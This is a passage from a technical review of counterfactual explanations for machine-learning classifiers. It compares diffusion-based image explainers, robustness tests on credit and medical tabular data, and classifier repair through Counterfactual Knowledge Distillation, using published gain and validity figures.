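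The exact figures are also uncertain. For PCG's default settings, a later table lists a semantic margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1, instead of the earlier 0.74 and 9.1. PCG leads on both measures with either set of figures.

PCG's scores also come from robust features. Its metric uses a ResNet-50, while the semantic margin uses an Inception-V3, so PCG did not directly optimise the features used to score it. However, both networks were adversarially trained and may fail to detect similar things. Human ratings would be a more independent test.

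Even a perfect semantic margin would not show whether a counterfactual explains the classifier, because the margin measures something close to the true label. For example, a classifier might label any animal with a collar a dog. Putting a collar on a cat is a genuine change, but the margin would be negative because the animal still resembles other cats. If the counterfactual also had a dog's convincing muzzle and ears, the margin would be positive, even if the collar alone had flipped the decision.

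### Restricting edits to named concepts

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets a user choose the change from a list of concepts instead of relying on a robust network's features. Its method, C-VCE, builds a "concept bottleneck" into the middle of a diffusion model. This layer predicts attributes such as "smiling" and "young" while the model removes noise from a portrait. The user switches an attribute on or off, and the later layers remove the noise accordingly. A mask computed from a classifier's gradient marks the regions relevant to the attribute, and the method pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

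Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a latent-space version of DVCE on celebrity portraits. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer decisions (97.9% against 99.8%), but its average pixel change was 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the C-VCE pictures and 3.8% of the DVCE pictures, which sometimes had glowing teeth.

Named concepts make an edit easy to describe, but unlike the other explainers, C-VCE mainly shows what its image generator associates with a smile, not what an existing classifier uses to detect one. This is because its concept predictor is part of the generator, and a separate classifier checks whether the edit succeeded. A concept list can also omit the feature that matters, such as the copyright tag in the earlier smile dataset, which switching "young" on and off would not reveal.

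The generator may also fail to make a change that would reveal how a classifier behaves. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in the data, the latent version of DVCE flipped the decision in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in only 1.3%. DVCE's beards looked pasted on, so some of its flips may be due to artefacts. C-VCE left the faces nearly unchanged, which Oueslati and colleagues present as respect for the data distribution. However, C-VCE therefore provides almost no evidence for someone auditing how a classifier treats women with facial hair.

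### Whether the picture describes the auxiliary model

The main objection to DVCE, made by Wang and colleagues, is that its edits depend on both the classifier being explained and the robust one, so they may not reflect how the first classifier decides. The two calculations with lighter hair show how this can happen even when every counterfactual flips the decision of the classifier being explained.

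One way to test for the problem is to generate explanations for a classifier that has learned nothing. Any class features in the resulting pictures, such as leopard spots, must then come from the robust classifier or the diffusion model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) included a network with random weights in its evaluation of DVCE. With cone projection, five of the six trained classifiers assigned the target class to between 84% and 99% of the pictures, and the sixth to 45%, while the random network assigned it to none. Requiring a flip therefore provides some protection, since it would have eliminated all of the random network's pictures, but it cannot show which visible changes a trained classifier responded to.

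The objection applies less directly to PCG, where the robust network supplies no gradient towards the target class. But the dog image that PCG starts from already has many features that the classifier may not use. If the classifier responds only to collars, an optimisation run to completion should restore the cat's muzzle and keep the collar, because that brings the final image closer to the original. A search that stops after a fixed number of steps may leave part of the dog's muzzle in place, and a viewer would mistake it for a reason for the classification.

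BTTF uses no auxiliary classifier. It first finds the initial noise from which a video diffusion model approximately reproduces the original video, then adjusts that noise using the gradient of the classifier being explained. Its text prompt is fixed and does not mention the target class, so the prompt cannot steer the generator toward that class.

In one test, Wang and colleagues produced videos that an action classifier would label "kicking". The videos showed a person stepping backwards, and nobody kicked. Many of the kicking videos in the training data showed a second person stepping back to avoid the kick, so the classifier had learned to treat stepping back as kicking. The change was therefore genuine, even though the true label stayed the same. A guide that encoded what kicking looks like might have added a raised leg and hidden the classifier's mistake.

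The action classifier had undergone adversarial training, so this case does not show that guidance from the classifier alone is enough for ordinary models. The emotion classifier had no such training, and an attack reduced its accuracy from 98.9% to zero. BTTF produced plausible facial expressions for it, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the flips came from pockets. The method takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce a four-second video.

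A robust guide is most likely to mislead when the original classifier relies on features that people don't notice, such as the camera grain in the earlier example. The guide steers the search towards changes people can see, so the explanation leaves out the grain.

### Small genuine changes that robust classifiers miss

Robust networks may also miss small changes that people can see. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) tested this with pictures whose true class had changed. They used a diffusion model to alter 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from SVHN (house numbers), aiming for each of the ten classes twice. The method pulled each picture towards both the new class and the original image, without using a classifier.

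Ordinary classifiers usually recognised the new class, but robust classifiers did very poorly and often gave the original label. Robust classifiers were also more likely to misclassify an unaltered training image when a picture of another class lay close to it. Yeats and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a classifier ignore some small but meaningful changes along with the meaningless ones.

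The distances between images may explain this. Adversarial training with a limit ε requires the model to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of a training image. On SVHN, many of the altered images were about 1 away from their originals. The regions around an original and its altered version then meet at ε = 0.5 and overlap at any larger limit, so images in the overlap would need two different labels. Training collapsed at ε = 0.5 and above, and Yeats and colleagues suggest this conflict as a cause. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 93.1% without adversarial training to 76.2% with ε = 1 and 58.4% with ε = 2.

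The study used one classifier design and two datasets of very small images, and the diffusion model sometimes failed to change a house number's class. The study's ε values are not directly comparable to those for larger photographs. Even so, the result raises a problem for explainers guided by robust models. If the robust classifier in DVCE ignores a thin stroke, it provides no gradient for adding that stroke, even if the stroke turns a 5 into a 6 and the original classifier correctly relies on it.

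The semantic margin could be wrong in a similar way. If the robust network is barely sensitive to the stroke, it would place the new 6 among the 5s, and the negative margin would make a valid counterfactual look adversarial. This probably does not explain REVISE's poor score on the animal photographs. If the robust network had been insensitive to REVISE's changes, the distance from the originals measured with that network would have been short, but it was almost nine times PCG's.

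## Tests that check a counterfactual against other models and nearby points

Anyone can compute the semantic margin of a finished counterfactual, however it was found. Researchers working with credit decisions and other tabular data have developed several more such tests. Some check the classifier's outputs on nearby inputs, and others check whether different models classify the counterfactual the same way. Small tabular classifiers train quickly, so researchers can retrain them hundreds of times and count how many counterfactuals still get the desired class.

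### A path to a real example

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed the connectedness test that Pawelczyk and colleagues also use. A counterfactual passes if a path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the predicted class stays the same along the path. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket fails because every path out crosses inputs that the model assigns to the original class.

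A program approximates the path with short steps. It finds the nearest training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the other class, then fills the space within that distance of the original input with random points. It keeps the points that the classifier assigns to the other class and links any two that lie close together. A group of linked points passes if it includes a correctly classified training example. Otherwise, the program searches further out until the group reaches such an example or stops growing.

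Laugel and colleagues applied this to five combinations of data and classifier. Between 29% and 81% of the test inputs had unconnected counterfactuals nearby. The 81% came from criminal recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected. Explainers still usually returned connected counterfactuals. On the recidivism records with the most unconnected counterfactuals around them, three explainers did so 94–98% of the time. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the share fell as low as 63%.

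The test passes some counterfactuals that it should reject. If a classifier copies the label of the nearest training record, every counterfactual passes, because the label never changes along the straight line from the counterfactual to that record. If the training data wrongly records one defaulter as having repaid, this classifier approves applicants in a small region around the error, and every counterfactual in that region counts as connected.

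A counterfactual can also pass the test by an indirect path. Suppose that darkening one cheek by 2.05 units makes the classifier output "blond" whatever the hair colour. Starting from the portrait with the darker cheek, lightening the hair by 7 units and then restoring the cheek keeps the label "blond" throughout and ends among ordinary blond portraits. The darker cheek therefore passes the test, even though cheeks have no effect on the label almost everywhere else. Inputs with many features allow many such indirect paths, which may be why early experiments by Laugel and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples pass the test.

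### Retraining the classifier

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactuals for one network and then trained 100 more, either from different random starting weights or with a single record removed from the training data. They counted how often the new networks classified a counterfactual differently from the first. The table shows the failure rates with new starting weights.

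| Data | Search for the nearest flip | Latent-space search | Nearest flip, then stable neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 35% | 6% |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| HELOC (US home-equity credit) | 61% | 15% | 0% |
| Seizure detection | 77% | 11% | 13% |
| Fetal heart recordings | 49% | 6% | 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 1% | 0% |

Removing one record invalidated 27–64% of the nearest flips. An ordinary adversarial attack on the seizure data had the worst result, with 94% of its flips failing under either kind of change.

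Pawelczyk and colleagues' latent-space search failed much less often than the unconstrained search, but a third of its counterfactuals for German Credit still depended on the random starting weights. Keeping the search near the manifold evidently reduces this fragility but does not remove it.

Moving a counterfactual further from the original input can make it less safe, because a network can have several boundaries and moving away from one may bring the counterfactual closer to another. In the "blond" pocket, going from t = 0.09 to t = 0.112 increases the distance from the original portrait but almost reaches the far edge. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. It cannot happen with a linear score, which has only one boundary, so moving further past it always leaves more room for error. On the Taiwanese data, the attack moved applicants by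 an average distance of 0.75, and 24% of its flips failed with new starting weights. The search for the nearest flip evidently did not find the minimum. It moved applicants by 2.65 on average, and 72% of its flips failed. Across the six datasets, distance explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in failure rates.

Black and colleagues therefore look for a confident prediction in a region where the score changes slowly. Their stable neighbour search starts from an existing counterfactual x′ and finds the point x″ within a distance δ that solves

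maximise ∫₀¹ s(t·x″) dt

where s is the probability that the network gives the desired class. The integral is the average of s along a straight line from a record of all zeros to x″. A narrow pocket covers little of that line, so the search tends to leave it. The supporting theorem considers changes only to the network's last layer and does not directly bound the failure rate, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments. The choice of zero as a starting point is also somewhat arbitrary, because its meaning depends on how someone has coded the features.

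A counterfactual can fail on a retrained model and still be a good explanation of the original. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of two equally accurate loan models. An applicant needs £5,000 more income to be approved under the first and £15,000 more under the second. Both models may have a single income threshold, in which case the £5,000 counterfactual correctly describes the first model's threshold even though it fails on the second model.

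### Sampling around the counterfactual

Some tests examine only the original classifier. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a counterfactual x′, typically 1,000 times, and record the classifier's probability of the desired class for each noisy copy. They then compute

R(x′) = mean of the probabilities − standard deviation of the probabilities

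A counterfactual passes if R is at least a threshold τ. R includes the second term because a mix of very high and very low probabilities can have a fairly high mean.

The test can reject a pocket, but it also rejects any counterfactual that has only just crossed a real boundary. Both happen with the bank that accepted incomes from £45,000 and also those between £38,000 and £38,100. Suppose the probability of acceptance is 1 for accepted incomes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of £10,000. Around £38,050, only about one sample in 250 falls in the pocket and about a quarter reach £45,000, so R is about −0.18. Around £45,000, half the samples are refused, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and R is zero. With τ = 0.5, both incomes fail, and the lowest income that passes is about £55,500.

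If a counterfactual fails, the RobX method of Dutta and colleagues moves it step by step towards a nearby training example that passes, until the counterfactual passes too. This makes the advice safer but the explanation less precise. The training example may differ from the applicant in age, savings and number of open loans, so all of these shift a little, including any that the classifier ignores.

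For training examples that pass with τ above 0.5, Dutta and colleagues prove that

Pr(f_new(x′) < 0.5) ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

where f_new is the retrained model's probability of the desired class. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the chance of failure is at most 20%. The proof assumes that the retrained models' average score at x′ is higher than R, and that their scores for training examples have a standard deviation of at most V. The first assumption takes for granted much of what one would like to establish, namely that a high R predicts a high score after retraining. The guarantee also doesn't cover the points between training examples where RobX usually stops.

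Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, adapted the idea to neural networks. They replace the standard deviation with a penalty for steep slopes:

R(x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖)

Here the xᵢ are k noisy copies of x′, and γ is the fastest rate at which any retrained model's score can change. If γ₀ is the corresponding limit for the original model, then for a margin ε

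Pr(f_new(x′) ≥ R(x′) − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γ₀)²σ²))

If R − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual very probably remains valid after retraining. The theorem assumes that the scores of possible retrained models average out to the original score at every input. This is doubtful for a pocket caused by random starting weights, since most retrained networks would not have it. The theorem also assumes that each new model's average score around x′ stays within ε/2 of the old model's average. Sampling more points around an old counterfactual cannot make a future model more favourable, but the formula still approaches certainty as k grows because this second assumption already limits how much that model can differ.

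The penalty is also large when there are many features. Hamman and colleagues use 40 features and σ = 0.1 for the HELOC data, so a noisy copy lies about 0.63 from x′ on average. Even if every copy scored 1, R would fall below 0.5 for any γ above about 0.8. Since γ is usually unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty with |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| in practice, and this version has no guarantee.

The test nevertheless worked well. When Hamman and colleagues retrained the network on HELOC from new starting weights, only 13.5% of the nearest counterfactuals remained valid. After they adjusted each counterfactual to pass the test, 98.5% remained valid, but the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.29.

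Both papers also tested the nearest real applicant whom the model accepts, which is about as close to the manifold as a counterfactual can get. On HELOC, 51% of these counterfactuals remained valid in Hamman and colleagues' experiment. Dutta and colleagues, who retrained a tree-based model on a different half of the data, found that 35–39% did. The failures show that even a realistic counterfactual can depend heavily on which model was trained, but they don't prove that these applicants lay in pockets, because many were probably borderline cases.

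### Oracles, detectors and the model's own samples

Another option is to test the counterfactual on a second classifier, called an oracle. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2021) proposed that a counterfactual should change the predictions of both the original model and the oracle. In an extended version, each class has its own oracle, and only the oracles for the old and new classes should respond strongly to the change. The non-adversarial rate (NA) applies the same principle, using an imitation of the original classifier as the second model.

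How to interpret an oracle's result depends on how the oracle was trained. If it was trained on true hair colours, using photographs in which beards and hair colour are unrelated, its prediction will not change when a beard is removed, so it will reject a counterfactual that correctly shows the first classifier's reliance on beards. If it was trained on the same biased photographs as the first classifier, it may accept the counterfactual, but then the test cannot show that both models are wrong.

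Outlier detectors check only whether the changed input looks like the data. Both Dutta and colleagues and Hamman and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. On HELOC, the detector classified about 88% of the nearest counterfactuals as typical, although only 13.5% of them remained valid after retraining. The detector can also reject stable examples. For the fetal heart recordings, Hamman and colleagues selected real training examples that passed their stability test. All of these remained valid after retraining, but the detector classified about two thirds as outliers.

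If a detector trained to recognise adversarial examples has learned to spot pixel noise, it is unlikely to flag a realistic portrait with a slightly darker cheek.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares counterfactuals with samples generated from the classifier itself. The samples start as random inputs, which are repeatedly adjusted towards a higher score for the target class, with a little noise added at each step. They show what the model has learned about that class. A counterfactual counts as unfaithful if it lies far from these samples on average, and as implausible if it lies far from real members of the class. The paper's search method, ECCCo, favours faithful counterfactuals. The table compares it with two other methods on California housing data, using an ordinary ensemble of networks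 and one also trained to generate realistic data. Lower numbers are better.

| Search | Ordinary: unfaithful | Ordinary: implausible | Generative: unfaithful | Generative: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE (latent space) | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, the latent-space search produced the most realistic counterfactuals, but they were hardly closer to the model's own samples than those of the Wachter method, so their realism came from the generator. With the generative ensemble, the same search did well on both measures because the model had learned something closer to the real data.

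The measure is not very sensitive, however. For one network that reads handwritten digits, all the searches scored between 0.243 and 0.248 for unfaithfulness. This includes the Wachter method, which scored 0.247 even though in one example it got a 9 classified as a 7 with an almost invisible change. Averaging over typical samples also penalises small genuine changes. If the samples for "accepted" mostly have very high incomes, a counterfactual at the £45,000 threshold will look unfaithful even though it reflects the bank's rule exactly. The sampling also needs gradients, so it can't be used on decision trees.

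### What agreement between models can establish

Adversarial examples often transfer to other models, perhaps partly because the models have learned the same non-robust features, such as the camera grain in the earlier example. A retrained classifier will probably respond to the grain too, so a counterfactual that adds it will pass. This is the right result for someone who wants to know what the model relies on, but it doesn't show that the person's hair has become blond.

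Transfer between models is less reassuring when they share an accidental flaw. Retraining from different starting weights leaves a mislabelled record in the training data, and every network that memorises it may accept the same small group of applicants. Black and colleagues also mention Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that attacks transfer because networks behave almost linearly over short distances.

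Adversarial examples transfer between very different models, yet up to 94% of the flips in the experiment by Black and colleagues failed on nearly identical models. One likely reason for the difference is that attackers can push an input well past the decision boundary, whereas a minimal search stops as soon as it crosses it.

Disagreement between models is not conclusive either. Suppose one loan model relies on the number of pets for all applicants, and an equally accurate model relies on savings instead. A counterfactual that adds two pets fails on the second model, but it accurately reflects how the first model treats applicants. DFKI's catalogue similarly notes that it is unclear whether explanations should agree across models at all.

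Combining the tests resolves some of these cases. If the pets counterfactual fails on other models but the first model gives the same answer for many similar applicants, the first model probably does rely on pets. If the answer also changes when the applicant's details change slightly, a pocket is more likely, although the counterfactual may just be close to a real boundary. Moving it a little further in the same direction would help distinguish the two, because the flip persists past a real boundary but disappears once the point leaves a pocket.

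### Applicants who follow fragile advice

An applicant who earns the recommended extra income may still be refused if the bank has updated its model in the meantime. Researchers working on robust recourse look for advice that still works after such updates.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested such methods on four tabular datasets. They trained five networks per dataset and made 200 altered versions of each, using eight kinds of change, such as new starting weights, resampled data or a different architecture. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over the eight kinds of change, and their average distance from the original record.

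| Method | Breast cancer: valid | Distance | HELOC: valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100% | 0.96 |

BetaRCE, a method from 2025, trains 32 models on resampled data and moves the counterfactual until, with 95% confidence, at least nine in ten such models would accept it. RobX needs only the original model and still did slightly better. On HELOC, both methods required applicants to make changes more than twice as large as those from the Wachter method.

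APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee that its counterfactuals will stay valid, but only under small random changes to the network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from new starting weights. Across the four datasets, the small changes altered about 1% of predictions on ordinary test records, while retraining altered nearly 5%. Such a guarantee is of little use to an applicant whose bank retrains its model from scratch.

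Another approach is to tell people how much a counterfactual can vary and still change the model's decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this by computing regions of counterfactuals instead of single points.

The bank could also promise to honour its earlier advice. Dutta and colleagues consider having the bank record every counterfactual it issues and accept anyone who later matches one, even if the new model would refuse them. They object that this would require a lot of storage and could be unfair, since the bank might accept an applicant who had asked for an explanation under the old model and refuse an almost identical one who had not. They also doubt that the bank should always honour old advice. After a severe economic downturn, a lender may have good reasons to refuse people it would have accepted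 the year before.

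## Experiments that use counterfactuals to repair classifiers

If counterfactuals reveal what a classifier wrongly relies on, developers should be able to use them to correct it. Researchers therefore test explainers by retraining a classifier on its own counterfactuals and measuring how much it improves. In an early comparison, SCE, the explainer that smooths the classifier, did far better than the others. Later experiments showed that explainers with a very low NA can also produce useful training data.

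### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The tests use a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe in detail. It needs a trained classifier, an explainer and a teacher, which can be a person or another program. One round has four steps:

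1. The explainer makes a counterfactual for each training image.
2. The teacher decides whether the causal feature has changed, meaning the feature that determines the true class.
3. If it has not changed, the counterfactual is "false", and CFKD adds it to the training data with the original label. If it has changed, the counterfactual is "true", and CFKD discards it.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

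Suppose almost all the blond people in a set of portraits are women, and the classifier has learned to use gender to predict hair colour. The explainer may change the prediction for a blond woman to "not blond" by making her face more masculine and leaving her hair alone. The teacher marks this counterfactual as false, and CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "blond". Blond men are now less rare in the data, so gender predicts hair colour less well. CFKD can work even if the original data contain no blond men, because the explainer creates them.

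Bender and colleagues also tried CFKD on a classifier that distinguished growing follicles from those at the earliest stage in images of rat ovary tissue. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger, and the classifier had learned to use size. Its counterfactuals at first changed follicle size. After CFKD they changed the inner cells, and accuracy, averaged over large and small follicles of both types, rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The original classifier therefore probably relied on size broadly, as the first counterfactuals suggested.

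CFKD outperformed five other correction methods on four of the five datasets in that paper. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, it came second, with 78.7% accuracy against 81.3% for the best method. The other methods had the advantage of labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also found CFKD the most consistently effective of five methods when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong. Bender co-wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The reproducibility study also used only SCE to make the counterfactuals, so it cannot show which explainers are most useful.

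### Gain

To compare explainers, researchers keep the repair procedure the same and change only the source of the counterfactuals. They report the gain:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

Both accuracies come from test data without the spurious correlation. If a classifier is right on 60% of these images before the repair and 80% afterwards, its error rate halves from 40% to 20%, so the gain is 50%. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse.

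In their SCE benchmark, Bender and colleagues measured these gains:

| Data and classifier | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ResNet | 93.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet | 69.6% | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Smiling with tag, transformer | 30.9% | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 22.0% | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% |

SCE performed best every time, although its lead on Camelyon17 was small. Gain generally rose with NA. On the tagged portraits with the ResNet, the two measures ranked all four explainers in the same order. The clearest exception was ACE on the squares, where it had a perfect NA but produced no gain because it had flipped so few decisions.

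Removing parts of SCE affected NA and gain differently. Without the step that restores unchanged regions, most counterfactuals on the squares did not change the misleading background. NA stayed almost the same, but gain fell from 93.4% to 68.7%. Removing the diffusion model more than halved NA, but the gain of 32.8% was still more than three times that of the best competing method.

### Low NA with high gain

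Zeid and Bender found a sharper mismatch between NA and gain on portraits in which most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. DiME had an NA of only 19.5%, meaning that about four fifths of its flips failed on the check model, but its gain was 21.7%. SCE-LITE-HQ had almost the same gain, 21.6%, with an NA of 100%. SCE had an NA of 98.9% and a gain of 15.0%.

The difference between DiME and SCE may be due to chance. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) describes a similar experiment, which started with a blond classifier that was wrong on 25.7% of 1,000 test images. At that error rate, the difference in gain amounts to about 17 images. DiME and SCE also ranked in the opposite order when *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the comparison.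 The table combines the blond classifier results from Bender and Morik (January), Zeid and Bender (March) and the October paper.

| Explainer | NA, March | NA, October | Gain, January | Gain, March | Gain, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 16.0% |
| ACE | 38.8% | 32.7% | 19.9% | 13.4% | 7.1% |
| FastDiME | 68.5% | 28.5% | −5.6% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| SCE | 98.9% | 96.5% | 23.4% | 15.0% | 23.4% |

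The October figures for DiME, ACE and SCE each come from a single run. SCE's 23.4% can also be calculated from the rise in accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1% that Bender and colleagues published in 2025, so it may not be a new measurement.

The squares provide stronger evidence of a mismatch because the October paper ran every explainer four times on them. DiME flipped both the classifier and its imitation on only 8.0% of the images, but its average gain was 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. SCE flipped both on 92.1% of the images and gained 90.6%. The difference between the two explainers was therefore much smaller in gain than in flip rate.

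This result also makes SCE's original lead on the squares dataset look less secure. DiME's gain was 9.3% in the SCE benchmark. FastDiME's gain was −3.3% there and 66.3% in October, and the accuracies in the 2025 CFKD paper imply a gain of 75.7%. SCE's gain stayed between 88.8% and 93.4% throughout, although the experiments differed in their details. SCE therefore seems reliably good on this dataset, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the experiment.

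A high NA does not guarantee a useful repair either. The October paper included an explainer called DAE, which makes the same kind of edit to every image. On the blond classifier, DAE had an NA of 95.4% but an average gain of only 5.0%, and the gain varied so much between runs that DAE may not have helped at all.

### Why the two measures disagree

CFKD learns only from false counterfactuals, whereas NA counts both true and false ones. Suppose an explainer lightens the hair in 100 portraits, and every flip carries over to the check model. Its NA is 100%, but the teacher discards all 100 pictures as true counterfactuals, and the classifier learns nothing. Suppose another explainer changes only the person's gender in 20 portraits and exploits pockets in the other 80. If only the first 20 flips carry over, its NA is 20%, but those 20 pictures show the mistake that needs correcting. DAE's edits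 change hair colour, gender and make-up together, so a teacher that looks only at the hair may discard many of them.

Bender and colleagues suggest that a modest number of good pictures may also be enough for simple datasets. This would explain DiME's large gain on the squares.

NA can also be too high, as it was for the invalid molecules. In 16 randomly chosen portraits, Bender and colleagues found that SCE often flipped the blond classifier's prediction by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. The October paper therefore treats gain as the most important measure and NA as a necessary but insufficient check.

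But gain has its own weakness as a test for adversarial examples. The teacher checks only whether the true label has changed, so it would mark both the removed beard and the slightly darker cheek from the earlier examples as false. Both pictures would enter the training data with the label "not blond", although only the beard is a feature the classifier uses throughout the data.

Training on the darker cheek is a form of on-manifold adversarial training, which made classifiers more accurate in some of the experiments by Stutz and colleagues. An explainer that produced many adversarial examples could therefore achieve a positive gain without explaining anything. Bender and colleagues reject this possibility, arguing that "a non-semantic edit teaches the student nothing" (the student is the classifier being repaired). They give no experiment to support this claim, and the results of Stutz and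 colleagues suggest that it is too strong, at least for realistic edits.

The controls in the 2025 CFKD paper do not show whether correctly labelled adversarial examples would help the classifier. In one, a teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, which shows that wrong labels are harmful. In another, a diffusion model varied the training images without targeting the classifier's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the tagged portraits, and did not change on the other three datasets. So extra variety alone explains little of CFKD's success, but these variations were not chosen to fool the classifier. A better control would train one copy of the classifier only on flips that carry over to the check model, and another on an equal number that do not, with correct labels for both.

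### The teacher's part in the result

In most of these experiments the teacher is an oracle, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes the tests repeatable, but a developer who had such data could use it to train the original classifier. An oracle can also classify thousands of images that a person would find tedious or ambiguous.

There is some evidence that human teachers can improve a classifier. On the squares dataset, Bender and colleagues compared a human teacher with an oracle and with a program that knew where the causal feature was. All three improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. But judging a square's brightness is much easier than judging a tissue sample, so the human result may not carry over to medical images.

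The gain from an explainer can also depend on how detailed the teacher's answers are. The October paper's own explainer, DiDAE, changes an image along one direction at a time in the internal representation of a large pretrained image model. Each direction ideally corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour, so the teacher can label a whole direction once instead of judging every picture. In a single run on the squares, this gave a gain of 80.1%, compared with 79.2% when an oracle judged each picture. On the blond portraits, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%.

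DiDAE can also test more directly whether a classifier relies on a feature broadly, because it can apply the same edit to many images. A quirk confined to one photograph would produce few flips across them. DiDAE first uses a simple imitation of the classifier to predict which edits will flip the decision. It then generates the edited images, runs the real classifier on them, and counts a flip only if the intended feature has moved in the right direction.

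Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. They had filtered its training data so that jets of water became a misleading clue. The imitation predicted 444 flips from changing the water jet, and 92 of these passed the full check, the most for any feature. It also predicted 309 flips from changing another direction, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", but only four passed.

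They then applied the method to a classifier of freight and passenger cars whose training data they had not altered. The classifier associated a view down railway tracks with freight cars, and would even label an empty track "freight car". The first author acted as the teacher and marked this association as spurious. One round of CFKD raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error. Many of the edits changed the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so the images were useful for repair but were not minimal counterfactuals.
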